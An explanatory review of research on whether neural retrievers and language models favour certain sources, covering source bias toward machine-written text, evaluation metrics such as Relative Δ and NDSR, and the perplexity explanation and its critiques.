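# Which sources language models and neural retrievers favour: the evidence

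## What does it mean for a model to prefer a source, and how is it measured?

Source preference is a systematic difference in how a search system or a language model treats the same content when only its source changes. Researchers study it in information retrieval, the science of search engines, and in work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text how to continue and answer text. The two fields overlap in AI search, where many chatbots now supplement parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and can state without reading a document, with retrieved passages. In this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component first fetches passages from the web or a private collection, and the language model then writes an answer with those passages in its input.

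The user of such a system sees a short answer and perhaps a few links. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, observe that the system filters and ranks information on the user's behalf, so a consistent preference for certain sources shapes what the user reads. "Preference" here means only a regularity in the system's output. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) use the word in *Whose Facts Win?* while denying that models are entities with preferences of their own.

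### One question through an AI search system

Suppose someone asks an AI search service how much rents rose in Leeds last year. The collection behind the service holds, among millions of other pages, a bulletin from the national statistics office, a newspaper article about that bulletin, a summary of the article that a language model wrote for a property website, and a forum post in which an anonymous account gives a different figure. (The case is invented, but the stages are the usual ones.)

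The retriever acts first. It searches the collection and returns the passages it scores as most relevant to the query. A lexical retriever scores passages by the words they share with the query, and the standard formula for this is BM25, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, write as a sum over the words of the query:

score = Σ log[(N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)] × (k₁ + 1) · tf / [k₁ · (1 − b + b · L) + tf]

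Here N is the number of passages in the collection, df the number of them that contain the word, tf the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L the passage's length divided by the average length; k₁ and b are constants. Rare words therefore count for more, and each repeat of a word adds less than the one before. The formula doesn't take account of the author or publisher, but a forum post that contains "rents in Leeds" twice may still outscore a statistics office bulletin with the phrase "private rental prices, Yorkshire and The Humber", purely because of the difference in wording.

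A dense (neural) retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the query's. A passage can therefore match a query without sharing any words with it. But the vector may reflect style and length as well as meaning, so two passages that state the same fact in different prose can receive different scores.

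A second model, the reranker, then reorders the passages the retriever has returned, and the service keeps only the top few, say five. A preference can enter at either stage, so Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested retrievers and rerankers separately in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They found a preference in both.

The answering model receives the remaining passages, often with a source label on each that states where the text came from, such as a newspaper's name or a web address. If the bulletin and the forum post both remain, the model has two figures for the same quantity. Whichever one it states, the answer uses that figure's source and may link to it. The model may also have learned a third figure in training.

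The answering model can use only the passages the retriever returns, and it may not favour the one ranked first. A preference measured at one stage therefore does not show what the whole system prefers. For example, a retriever might favour the property website's summary while the answering model favours the statistics office. If the retriever returns both the summary and the office's bulletin, the two preferences could largely cancel out. If it drops the bulletin, the answering model's preference for official statistics has no effect, however strong it is.

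### Three senses of "source"

The studies in this field use one word for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from that.

In retrieval research, the source usually means the author of a text, either a person or a language model. Dai and colleagues coined the term "source bias" for the finding that neural retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Source bias is narrower than source preference in general. The retriever receives no information about authorship, so it can respond to authorship only through properties of the text that correlate with it.

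Source can also mean the channel by which information reaches the model: its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training), a retrieved document, or the user's message. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge or another document. To measure which channel a model favours, they keep the question constant and count how often its answer follows each side.

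Finally, the source may be the publisher named in the label. Khan and colleagues study this using real outlets, journals and shops, while Schuster and colleagues use made-up newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media accounts.

A single passage has a source in each of these senses. In the Leeds case, the author of the property website's summary is a machine, the channel is a retrieved document and the publisher is the website. If the user had pasted the same text into the chat, only the channel would have changed. So a result about one sense does not carry over to another without further evidence. For example, if a retriever ranks machine-written prose highly, that is no reason to expect an answering model to favour a passage labelled "written by AI".

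### Holding the content fixed

Counting how often a system returns or cites a source cannot establish that it prefers that source. If an AI search service cites a statistics office far more often than forums, the office may simply publish more of what people ask about, write more clearly or be right more often. Researchers usually address this with a matched-content experiment, in which they keep the content the same, change the source and check whether the system's output changes.

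For authorship, this means pairing each human-written text with a language model's rewrite of it. Dai and colleagues took two collections from before the spread of language models, 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers (SciFact) and 109,739 passages from Wikipedia (NQ320K), and prompted the language model Llama 2 with little more than "Please rewrite the following text". ChatGPT also rewrote the smaller collection. They then merged originals and rewrites into one collection. Such test collections come with human judgements of which passages are relevant to which queries, and since each rewrite has nearly the same meaning as its original, researchers can apply the original's judgements to it without new annotation.

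This comparison is valid only if the rewrites preserved the meaning of the originals. One check is to search the two collections separately. On SciFact, Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, put a relevant passage first for 54.0 per cent of queries among the human-written texts and 55.7 per cent among the rewrites, so rewriting had not made relevant passages harder to find. Huang and colleagues (2025), who used the same method on eight collections, also read 200 random pairs from each and confirmed that the meaning was preserved. The paired texts may still differ in other ways, such as length, to which retrievers can be sensitive. The NQ320K rewrites average 174 words, against 200 for the originals. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) therefore lengthened the machine-written passages and repeated the comparison.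 Length changed the size of the preference, but not its direction in the retrievers where it was most consistent.

Even with such checks, this design cannot separate the effect of the author from the effect of style, because rewriting changes both. It measures a response to the way machines write, so a person who wrote in the same manner would presumably get the same benefit.

Preference for a publisher is easier to measure, because the label can change while the text stays the same. Khan and colleagues showed models two versions of a news story with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet, and asked the models to select the one with the higher journalistic standards. An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it won, and 50 per cent would mean indifference. Schuster and colleagues instead gave models two conflicting tables about a fictional person,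 building or event. The tables differ in a single entry, such as a date of birth, and each is labelled with its source. Because the subjects are fictional, the model has no parametric knowledge of them. The newspapers and agencies are fictional too, so the result concerns newspapers as a kind of source, not the reputation of one title.

Such comparisons are subject to position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the prompt. Some models choose the first of two tables most of the time, regardless of content. If the government table had always come first, this bias would have looked like a preference for government sources. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders and average the results. Schuster and colleagues ran all 7,440 of their conflicting pairs in both orders.

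Labels can mislead the experimenter in less obvious ways. Schuster and colleagues gave newspapers high or low circulation figures, but a preference for the higher figure could have been simply a preference for large numbers. When they replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID" and kept the same numbers, the preference vanished, so the size of the numbers alone did not explain it.

Researchers also use the simpler method of asking the model which of two sources is more credible, but its answers are a poor guide to its behaviour. In 38 of the 195 cases that Schuster and colleagues compared, the model named one source as more credible but leaned significantly towards the other when it had to resolve a conflict. Khan and colleagues also found that the agreement between stated and observed rankings varied widely, and they recommend testing a model under conditions close to its actual use.

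### Two measures for ranked lists

The older measure of source bias, Relative Δ, builds on a standard score for search results called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Each relevant passage earns a credit of 1/log₂(1 + rank), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. NDCG is the sum of these credits divided by the highest sum any ordering could reach. It runs from 0 to 1 and often appears as a percentage. NDCG@5 counts only the first five places, and NDCG@1 only the first.

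To get two scores from one merged list, the researcher computes NDCG once with the machine-written passages counted as irrelevant and once with the human-written ones counted as irrelevant, leaving the order untouched. If a query has one relevant passage, and its machine-written twin comes first while the original comes third, then at a cut-off of three the machine score is 1 and the human score 0.5. After averaging each score over all queries,

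Relative Δ = (human score − machine score) / (half their sum) × 100.

A negative value means that the machine-written versions did better. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested Contriever on the merged SciFact collection after further training it on a large set of search queries. They report an NDCG@1 of 24.0 for human-written passages and 31.0 for machine-written ones. The difference is −7.0 and the average is 27.5, so Relative Δ is −25.5. A relevant original came first for 72 of the 300 test queries and a relevant rewrite for 93. Together that is 55 per cent of the queries, close to the figures for either collection alone, because each original competes with its rewrite for first place in the merged collection.

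The formula as Xion and Nejdl print it leaves out the factor of one half and would give −12.7. Their tables include this factor. One table contains a value of −117.2, which is outside the printed formula's range of −100 to 100.

The same gap between two scores gives a larger Relative Δ when both scores are low. A gap of 15 points gives −22 if the scores are 60 and 75, but −120 if they are 5 and 20. Relative Δ also shrinks as the cut-off moves down the list, because a twin that misses first place usually appears soon after. For the same retriever and collection, Xion and Nejdl report −25.5 at the first place and only −5.5 over the first five. Values of Relative Δ are therefore comparable only at the same cut-off.

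Huang and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that NDCG mixes the source of a passage with its relevance. They construct a list of ten passages in which human-written ones hold ranks 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The first two earn no credit because nobody has judged their relevance, as often happens in real test collections, while the machine-written passages at ranks 3 and 4 were judged relevant. The machine-written passages therefore receive more discounted credit, 0.93 to 0.68, although human-written passages fill six of the ten places, including the top two.

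Their alternative, the normalised discounted source ratio (NDSR), ignores relevance. It keeps the weights 1/log₂(1 + rank) and computes the share of the total weight that each kind of author holds. ΔNDSR@5 is the human share of the top five minus the machine share, and it runs from −1, where every passage is machine-written, to +1, where every passage is human-written. Take a list with machine-written passages at ranks 1, 3 and 5:

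| Rank | Author | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | machine | 1.00 |
| 2 | human | 0.63 |
| 3 | machine | 0.50 |
| 4 | human | 0.43 |
| 5 | machine | 0.39 |

The weights add up to 2.95. The machine-written passages account for 1.89 of that, or 64 per cent, and the human-written ones for 1.06, or 36 per cent, so ΔNDSR@5 is about −0.28. Counting the passages equally, three against two, would have given −0.20. The weighting can also change the sign. If the three machine-written passages had been at ranks 3, 4 and 5, the result would have been about +0.11. On the constructed list of ten, the measure is about +0.31 in favour of the human side, whereas NDCG indicates the opposite preference.

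A ΔNDSR of zero means indifference only if the collection holds equal numbers of human and machine-written texts. This is true by design when every human passage is paired with a machine-written rewrite, but not in HC3, a collection of questions with 58,500 human answers and 26,900 from ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues added HC3 to their 2025 study because its machine-written texts are original answers rather than rewrites. A retriever that picked passages from HC3 at random would score about +0.37. ΔNDSR also ignores relevance, so a useless passage in second place counts as much as a good one in the same position.

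Both numbers, like any measure of source bias, depend on the collection and the queries as well as the retriever. The same 2025 paper shows that lexical retrievers favour human-written passages when people wrote the queries, but that this preference weakens or reverses when GPT-4 has rephrased them, even though the scoring formula is unchanged.

### A measure for answers

An answering model produces no ranked list to score, so Schuster and colleagues use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. The prompt ends with a multiple-choice question whose two options, A and B, are the conflicting entries. The researchers record the probability of each letter and rescale the two to sum to one, once without source labels and once with them. The source preference is the probability of an answer with labels minus its probability without them.

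An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Two tables give different birth years for the same woman. The table with 1986 will be labelled as coming from a civil registry, and the table with 1987 as coming from a social media user. The model tends to favour whichever table comes first.

| Place of the registry's table | P(1986), no labels | P(1986), with labels | Source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
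| First | 0.62 | 0.78 | +0.16 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.52 | +0.14 |

The average is +0.15, in favour of the registry. Judged by the labelled prompts alone, the model would seem to defer strongly to the registry in the first row and hardly at all in the second. Compared with the unlabelled baseline, however, the labels had about the same effect in both rows. Schuster and colleagues report such values in percentage points, so they would give this average as 15.

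The measure probably understates source preference in some models. If a model gives the first table a probability of 0.98 regardless of its contents, a label on that table can add at most 0.02. Schuster and colleagues find that models with more position bias show less source preference (a rank correlation of −0.4), so they consider their estimates conservative. The set-up is also narrow, with tables instead of prose, a forced choice and no step-by-step reasoning. They warn that other forms of evaluation could give different results.

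### Preference and error

None of these numbers shows that a system has made a mistake. An answering model would often do better to favour the more reliable source than to have a source preference of zero. Suppose that civil registries get birth years right 95 per cent of the time and anonymous accounts 60 per cent (both figures invented), that their errors are independent, and that exactly one of the two is right. The chance that the registry is right is then 0.95 × 0.40 / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60), or about 93 per cent. A reader with no other evidence should therefore move from 50 to 93 per cent on seeing the labels, which is a source preference of +0.43. By that standard, the model in the earlier invented example relies on the registry too little.

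Sources are hard to rank by reliability because reliability depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues call their approach descriptive and hold that no perfect ranking exists apart from context. They give the example of NASA, which has more authority than most sources on the moon landing. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although newspapers usually rank above individuals. They add that lobbies can influence institutions. Some models do adjust to the subject, and it would be strange to call this a bias that needs correcting. Khan and colleagues found that the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19 per cent when they were about computer vision.

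Some preferences, however, look wrong even without data on reliability, because they are inconsistent. Khan and colleagues report that models often assign different levels of prestige to a newspaper described as "established in year Y" and one described as "K years old", although the two phrases state the same fact.

When a human-written passage is paired with a machine-written rewrite, the two have the same meaning and relevance by construction. A retriever is supposed to score relevance, which gives no grounds here for ranking one kind above the other. Zero is therefore a sensible benchmark for the difference between them, and a consistent departure from it is a fault in how the retriever scores relevance. The rewrites may be clearer and serve users better, but neither Relative Δ nor ΔNDSR measures the effect on readers.

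## Do neural retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text?

Many neural retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text of the same meaning, though usually by a modest margin. The first experiments suggested that all of them do, but every retriever tested was trained on the same large set of search queries. When researchers tested a wider range, they found some retrievers with no consistent preference and a few that strongly favour human-written text.

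### The first experiments

Dai and colleagues discovered source bias by merging human-written texts with language models' rewrites of them. The finding depends on the rewrites keeping the meaning, so besides searching the two collections separately they compared each rewrite with its original. An embedding model from OpenAI turned every text into a vector, and most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. An embedding model can miss a small change of fact, so the human check is more convincing. For 50 queries from each collection, at least three people compared an original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which. The majority called the two equally relevant in every SciFact case and in 98 per cent of the NQ320K cases. They also saw no difference in quality in 86 and 90 per cent of cases respectively. (The judges were the authors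 and their colleagues.)

The study covered four dense retrievers, ANCE, BERM, TAS-B and Contriever, and two lexical ones, BM25 and the older TF-IDF. These are their values of Relative Δ at the first place (negative values favour machine-written text):

| Retriever | SciFact, Llama 2 rewrites | SciFact, ChatGPT rewrites | NQ320K, Llama 2 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −47.0 | −31.4 | −26.9 |
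| BERM | −37.0 | −32.8 | −51.8 |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | −22.1 | −7.1 |
| Contriever | −25.5 | −31.6 | −22.6 |
| TF-IDF | +25.6 | +30.5 | +70.5 |
| BM25 | +23.9 | 0.0 | +16.5 |

All twelve values for the dense retrievers are negative. A Relative Δ of −30 means that when a relevant passage comes first, it is the machine-written version 57.5 per cent of the time and the human-written version 42.5 per cent of the time.

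SciFact has only 300 test queries, so differences of this size could be due to chance. If a rewrite and its original were equally likely to rank first, a split at least as uneven as Contriever's 93 to 72 would occur more than one time in ten. The NQ320K result is much firmer, because the same retriever put a relevant rewrite first about 2,540 times there and a relevant original about 2,030 times.

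Xion and Nejdl reproduced the results for the four dense retrievers, and their figures match the originals exactly. They used the same collections and models, and copied the details for BERM from the original paper, so the match confirms the calculation but adds no independent evidence. They also cite studies by Xu and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues that found retrieval models prefer AI-generated images and videos too.

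### Sixteen collections

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test with *Cocktail*, a benchmark of 16 collections that each mix human-written texts with Llama 2's rewrites. Fifteen are older collections from fields such as web search, biomedicine, finance and fact checking. Language models may have seen these in training, so the researchers built the sixteenth, NQ-UTD, from 80 queries and 800 documents about events between November 2023 and January 2024.

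All eight dense retrievers and both rerankers tested favoured machine-written text on average, with Relative Δ between −25.1 and −36.0. The average across the ten was most negative on TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers, at −67.8. It was positive, indicating a slight preference for human text, only on HotpotQA (+1.9). The average on NQ-UTD was −39.3, so the preference for machine-written text does not depend on old texts that the rewriting model might have memorised.

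Single results in this benchmark are much less stable than the averages. DRAGON, another dense retriever, has a Relative Δ of −111.1 on a collection with 43 queries. Both studies use SciFact, but for Cocktail, Llama 2 rewrote it again with a slightly different prompt. Contriever's Relative Δ went from −25.5 to +1.5, and BM25's from +23.9 to +1.1. A preference measured on one small collection with one set of rewrites is therefore weak evidence about a retriever.

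Dai and colleagues also concluded from Cocktail that better retrievers have more source bias. They report a correlation of −0.77 between the neural models' ranking quality and Relative Δ, but the averages in their tables give only about −0.6 for the ten models. Among BERT models of four sizes, the larger ones ranked passages better and favoured machine-written text more strongly. If this held generally, good search results would come with source bias.

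### Retrievers without a steady preference

All eight dense retrievers in Cocktail were trained on MS MARCO, Microsoft's collection of search queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl point out that the same is true of the four in the original study. Neither study could separate the effect of this kind of training, called relevance supervision, from that of neural retrieval in general.

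In 2026, Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers with different training on 14 of the Cocktail collections. Five had relevance supervision. Another five were general-purpose embedding models, which developers train on broad mixtures of text pairs for search and other tasks. The last three were unsupervised, meaning that they had learned without relevance labels. (The boundaries are not strict, since some general-purpose models may have had search data in their mixtures.)

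Negative values of the measure, ΔNDSR@5, again mean that a retriever favours machine-written text. The table gives scores for seven of the retrievers on three collections, and the number of collections on which each leaned towards machine-written text.

| Retriever | Training | MS MARCO | TREC-COVID | Climate-FEVER | Machine-leaning, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | relevance supervision | −0.042 | −0.162 | −0.314 | 14 |
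| DRAGON | relevance supervision | −0.083 | −0.134 | −0.091 | 14 |
| GTE | general-purpose | −0.074 | −0.236 | −0.080 | 13 |
| BGE | general-purpose | −0.021 | +0.014 | −0.038 | 7 |
| BCE | general-purpose | +0.084 | −0.025 | +0.642 | 2 |
| Contriever | unsupervised | +0.280 | −0.135 | −0.003 | 7 |
| SimCSE | unsupervised | +0.384 | +0.162 | +0.070 | 1 |

The five retrievers with relevance supervision favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, and the difference was statistically significant in 61. The effect is not large, with each retriever's average difference between −0.10 and −0.12. This means that machine-written passages hold about 55 or 56 per cent of the weight in the top five, compared with 50 per cent for a retriever with no preference. The largest single difference, −0.340 for the retriever coCondenser on TREC-COVID, corresponds to 67 per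 cent.

The other eight do not all lean the same way. GTE behaves much like the retrievers with relevance supervision, while BCE strongly favours human-written text. On Climate-FEVER, human-written passages hold 82 per cent of the weight in BCE's top five. The unsupervised version of Contriever, which is not the version in the earlier studies, ranges from +0.280 on MS MARCO to −0.273 on HotpotQA. Xion and Nejdl found the same variety among unsupervised retrievers. The unsupervised version of E5 favoured machine text on SciFact (Relative Δ of −117.2) but human text on NQ320K (+51.0). In the 2026 comparison it leaned the same way on SciFact and on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K. Two versions of AugTriever showed little preference on SciFact but a very strong one for machine text on NQ320K (−95.6 and −91.3).

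These results also weaken the idea that good retrieval has to come with source bias. BGE and DRAGON find relevant passages about equally well, with average NDCG@5 scores of 0.60 and 0.59 over the 14 collections, but BGE's average preference is only −0.013, against −0.099 for DRAGON. BCE and SimCSE lean furthest towards human text, but their NDCG@5 scores are only 0.47 and 0.26. A retriever that often misses relevant passages may be ranking by other properties of the text, and those could favour either human or machine authors.

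Relevance supervision is the best available predictor of source bias, and further training on MS MARCO makes unsupervised retrievers favour machine-written text more. Researchers disagree about why. *Perplexity Trap* (2025), for example, attributes the preference to retrievers overrating low-perplexity text.

The 13 retrievers come from papers published between 2020 and 2024, so the comparison does not show how embedding models from 2025 and 2026 behave. Huang and colleagues did test newer machine-written text, replacing the Llama 2 rewrites in five collections with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model. All five retrievers with relevance supervision still favoured the machine-written version on all five collections, by 0.006 to 0.250.

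### How much is due to length?

Llama 2's rewrites are shorter than the originals in nearly all the Cocktail collections, by up to 19 per cent. Dense retrievers tend to score short passages higher, so source bias might have been a preference for brevity. To test this, Huang and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, write a longer version of every human-written passage. These versions were 3 to 45 per cent longer than the originals, so any advantage from brevity would now favour the human-written text.

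The retrievers with relevance supervision still favoured machine text in 64 of the 70 combinations, but the preference became much weaker. The number of combinations with a significant preference for machine text fell from 61 to 34. DRAGON's average went from −0.099 to −0.039 and TAS-B's from −0.115 to −0.043.

Length may therefore explain much of the original effect, but it doesn't explain all of it. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much, because it changed the rewriting model as well as the length, and it put the machine-written passages at a disadvantage instead of making the lengths equal. With passages of equal length, the preference would probably fall between the two sets of figures.

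### Lexical retrievers and rerankers

Lexical retrievers mostly favour human-written text because they score passages on the query words they contain. A typical machine rewrite keeps about 80 per cent of the original's distinct words on SciFact and about 60 per cent on NQ320K. If a query contains a word that the rewrite has replaced, BM25 counts it towards the original's score but not the rewrite's. Dai and colleagues suggest that people's queries are also closer in style to human-written passages.

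BM25's preference is much less consistent than that of retrievers with relevance supervision. It favoured human-written text on 11 of the 16 Cocktail collections, and its average Relative Δ across all 16 was +22.0. The three collections that share the MS MARCO passages average +94.2, while the other thirteen average only +5.3. BM25 favoured machine-written text on five collections, most strongly on NFCorpus, a biomedical collection (−29.5). It seems to favour whichever version uses the words of the query.

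A reranker can reverse BM25's preference for human-written text. It reads the query and a passage together, which takes more computation than comparing vectors, so it usually handles only the top results of a first search. Dai and colleagues used BM25 to select 100 passages per query from SciFact, then passed them to monoT5, a reranker built on the language model T5. In BM25's order, a relevant human-written passage came first for 26.7 per cent of queries and a relevant machine-written one for 21.0 per cent. After reranking, the figures were 19.7 and 39.7 per cent, so the machine-written passages came first about twice as often.

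Dai and colleagues also report that bias from the first stage tends to carry over into reranking and even grow there, but the averages in Cocktail give this little support:

| First stage | Relative Δ before reranking | After MiniLM reranker | After monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +22.0 | −32.9 | −29.2 |
| DRAGON | −36.0 | −36.5 | −33.7 |

The two first stages are 58 points apart before reranking but only about 4 points apart after it. In this set-up the reranker almost entirely determines whether human or machine text ranks first, so replacing a biased dense retriever with BM25 would do little to reduce the bias if a biased reranker followed it.

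### When machine-written pages fill the collection

The experiments so far all use equal numbers of human and machine texts. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, instead simulated a web in which the share of machine-written pages grows. They took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google's search interface. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap language model, then wrote 20 more pages per query, each combining material from randomly selected originals. They added these one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages for each query were synthetic. At each step, either BM25 or GPT-5-nano as a reranker selected the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them.

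| Synthetic share of the pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Synthetic pages ended up with about 80 per cent of the top ten, while the accuracy of the answers hardly changed. It would be easy to read this as source bias on a grand scale. But a ranking that ignored authorship would already have given synthetic pages 67 per cent of the places at the last step, so the excess to explain is 13 or 14 points. (It was larger halfway through, at 18 points for BM25 and 26 for GPT-5-nano.)

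That excess has good explanations other than authorship. The synthetic pages were more often correct. GPT-5-mini, used as the judge, rated 66.8 per cent of them as agreeing with the reference answer, against 51.7 per cent of the originals. If each synthetic page combines several sources, it has more chances to include the answer, but the judge may also have overrated these pages because it comes from the same model family as GPT-5-nano, which wrote them. The pages were also designed to rank well. The prompt told GPT-5-nano to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation and to use rare, informative keywords from the original pages, and BM25 gives such words the most weight.

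BM25's result is the clearest sign that something other than source bias affected the outcome. In the matched comparisons, BM25 favours human-written text if anything, yet in this experiment it let through as many synthetic pages as the language model did. The experiment did not include a dense retriever, so it cannot show how one would have ranked the same pages.

A second pool of synthetic pages supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues had the model write clickbait without using the originals and then replace names and figures with plausible wrong ones, and only 38.4 per cent of the pages were correct. When these pages made up 67 per cent of the pool, they filled 19 per cent of the top ten places under BM25 and 0.1 per cent under GPT-5-nano. They differ from the originals in much more than authorship, so this is not a clean test of source bias either. Still, a reranker with a strong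 preference for machine-written prose as such would be unlikely to exclude them almost completely.

The experiment shows that synthetic pages can take over search results without any retriever being biased towards them, and that checking answer accuracy would do little to reveal this. It is a simulation and does not measure how often real AI search products cite machine-written pages. In the last round with the optimised pages, synthetic pages received 87 per cent of the answering model's citations under BM25 and 82 per cent under GPT-5-nano. A reader who checked those citations would seem to find several separate sources in agreement, although all the synthetic pages drew on the same ten originals.

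## Why do retrievers come to prefer machine-written text?

Retrievers probably learn much of this preference from relevance supervision, because the passages that people mark as relevant already resemble machine-written text in small ways. An earlier explanation is that retrievers overrate predictable text because they are built from language models. Predictability may well play a part, but the evidence for this can't separate its effect from that of other differences between machine and human prose.

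### Contrastive training

A dense retriever usually starts as a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has learned to guess hidden words from the words around them. Contrastive training turns it into a search tool. Each training example consists of a query, a passage that someone marked as relevant to it (the positive), and some other passages (the negatives). A passage's score s is the dot product of its vector and the query's. Training then tries to reduce a number called the loss:

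loss = −log [ e^s(positive) / Σ e^s(candidate) ]

The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, so the fraction is the model's probability that the positive is the right choice.

Suppose the positive has a score of 2 and two negatives have scores of 1 and 0. The probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. The training procedure changes the model's weights slightly, pulling the positive's vector towards the query's and pushing the negatives' vectors away. If the scores become 2.2, 0.9 and −0.1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.32. The procedure repeats this step for very many queries.

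The negatives usually come from two places. In-batch negatives are the positives of other queries in the same training batch. Hard negatives are passages that a retriever such as BM25 ranks high for the query but that nobody marked as relevant. Unsupervised retrievers use the same kind of loss with pairs that need no human labels, such as two excerpts from one document.

The training loss does not directly measure meaning, so if positive passages tend to be better edited than negative ones, the model can reduce its loss by scoring well-edited passages higher, whatever the query.

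### The case for perplexity

*Perplexity Trap* bases its explanation on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every word of a passage a probability of one in ten, the passage's perplexity would be 10. Language models write by choosing probable words, so their rewrites usually have lower perplexity than the originals. A retriever that scored predictable text higher would therefore favour machine-written passages.

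The researchers first had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, which the retriever ANCE scored higher. On each of three collections, the correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8. For each collection and temperature, human judges compared 20 originals with their rewrites and found the two equally relevant in at least 95 per cent of cases.

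Small changes of meaning could still have affected the scores. The researchers therefore used two-stage least squares, a method from economics that estimates a causal effect using an "instrument", a variable that shifts the suspected cause but is unrelated to the confounding factors. Their instrument is authorship, S, which is 1 for machine-written passages and 0 for human-written ones.

Stage 1: perplexity = β₁ · S + remainder

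Stage 2: score = β₂ · (β₁ · S) + remainder

Stage 1 predicts a passage's perplexity from its authorship alone, which leaves out differences due to subject matter. A research paper is less predictable than small talk, whoever wrote it. Stage 2 relates the retriever's score to the predicted perplexity, and β₂ is the estimated effect of one unit of perplexity on the score.

When the instrument has only two values, the whole procedure reduces to one division:

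β₂ = (mean machine score − mean human score) / (mean machine perplexity − mean human perplexity)

If rewrites scored 0.2 higher than originals and had a perplexity 0.4 lower (both figures invented), β₂ would be 0.2 / −0.4 = −0.5. This ratio is the effect of perplexity on the score only if authorship affects the score solely through perplexity, an assumption that *Perplexity Trap* states in an appendix.

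The assumption is doubtful because the rewrites are also mostly shorter than the originals, and length changes the strength of the preference. If length replaced perplexity in the calculation, the numerator would stay the same and the result would look like an effect of length. The regression therefore measures how much a retriever favours machine-written text, but attributing that preference to perplexity depends entirely on the assumption.

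The estimates also vary more than the paper's summary suggests. Of the 18 combinations of six retrievers and three collections, 10 gave a significant negative effect, but only one of those was on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. On TREC-COVID, the estimates for ANCE and RoBERTa were slightly positive but not significant, even though both retrievers clearly ranked machine-written text higher there (Relative Δ of −33.6 and −48.1 over the first three places). The regression compares average scores over all relevant passages, and these averages may differ little even when one source is favoured at the top of the ranking.

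*Perplexity Trap* also uses a theorem to argue that retrievers inherit the preference from language modelling. It compares the language-modelling loss, which serves as a proxy for perplexity, with a retrieval loss equal to minus the passage's score. Under the theorem's conditions, each entry in the gradient of the retrieval loss is a positive multiple of the corresponding entry in the gradient of the language-modelling loss. To a first approximation, a change that makes every word of a passage more predictable therefore also raises the passage's score.

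These conditions are strict. The averaged vectors of a query and its relevant passage must point in exactly the same direction, and after retrieval training the encoder must be an exact inverse of the layer that predicts words. The retrieval loss in the proof has no negatives, so the theorem cannot show how the choice of training passages matters. The theorem also suggests that unsupervised retrievers should prefer machine-written text, but some of them favour human-written text.

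### Correcting scores for perplexity

The paper's repair, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), uses the estimated coefficient directly:

corrected score = score − β₂ × perplexity

Since β₂ is normally negative, the correction adds more to the scores of less predictable passages. The researchers estimated β₂ for each retriever from 128 pairs of originals and rewrites, then re-sorted the top ten results for each query. On DL19, a set of web search queries, TAS-B's Relative Δ over the top three results went from −49.2 to −10.0. But in 5 of the 18 combinations, the correction overshot and left the retriever with a stronger preference for human-written text than it previously had for machine-written text. For ANCE on SCIDOCS, for example, Relative Δ went from −1.6 to +26.3.

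The loss in ranking quality was under two points of NDCG@3 in all but one case, BERT on TREC-COVID, which fell from 53.7 to 45.9. The method takes little computation to run, since an operator can compute perplexities when building the index. The operator can also choose a larger coefficient to favour human-written text. However, the method's success is weak evidence about the cause of the preference, because correcting for any other quantity that separates machine-written from human-written text could shift the ranking in the same direction.

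### Can the findings on perplexity all hold?

Xion and Nejdl tested the explanation on individual pairs. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever's encoder to measure perplexity from the retriever's own representation of the text. For each query, they checked whether a relevant passage or its rewrite had lower perplexity, and whether that version also got the higher score. If lower perplexity raised scores, this should happen well over half the time. For Contriever on SciFact, it happened in 42.2 per cent of pairs without MS MARCO training and in 46.1 per cent with it.

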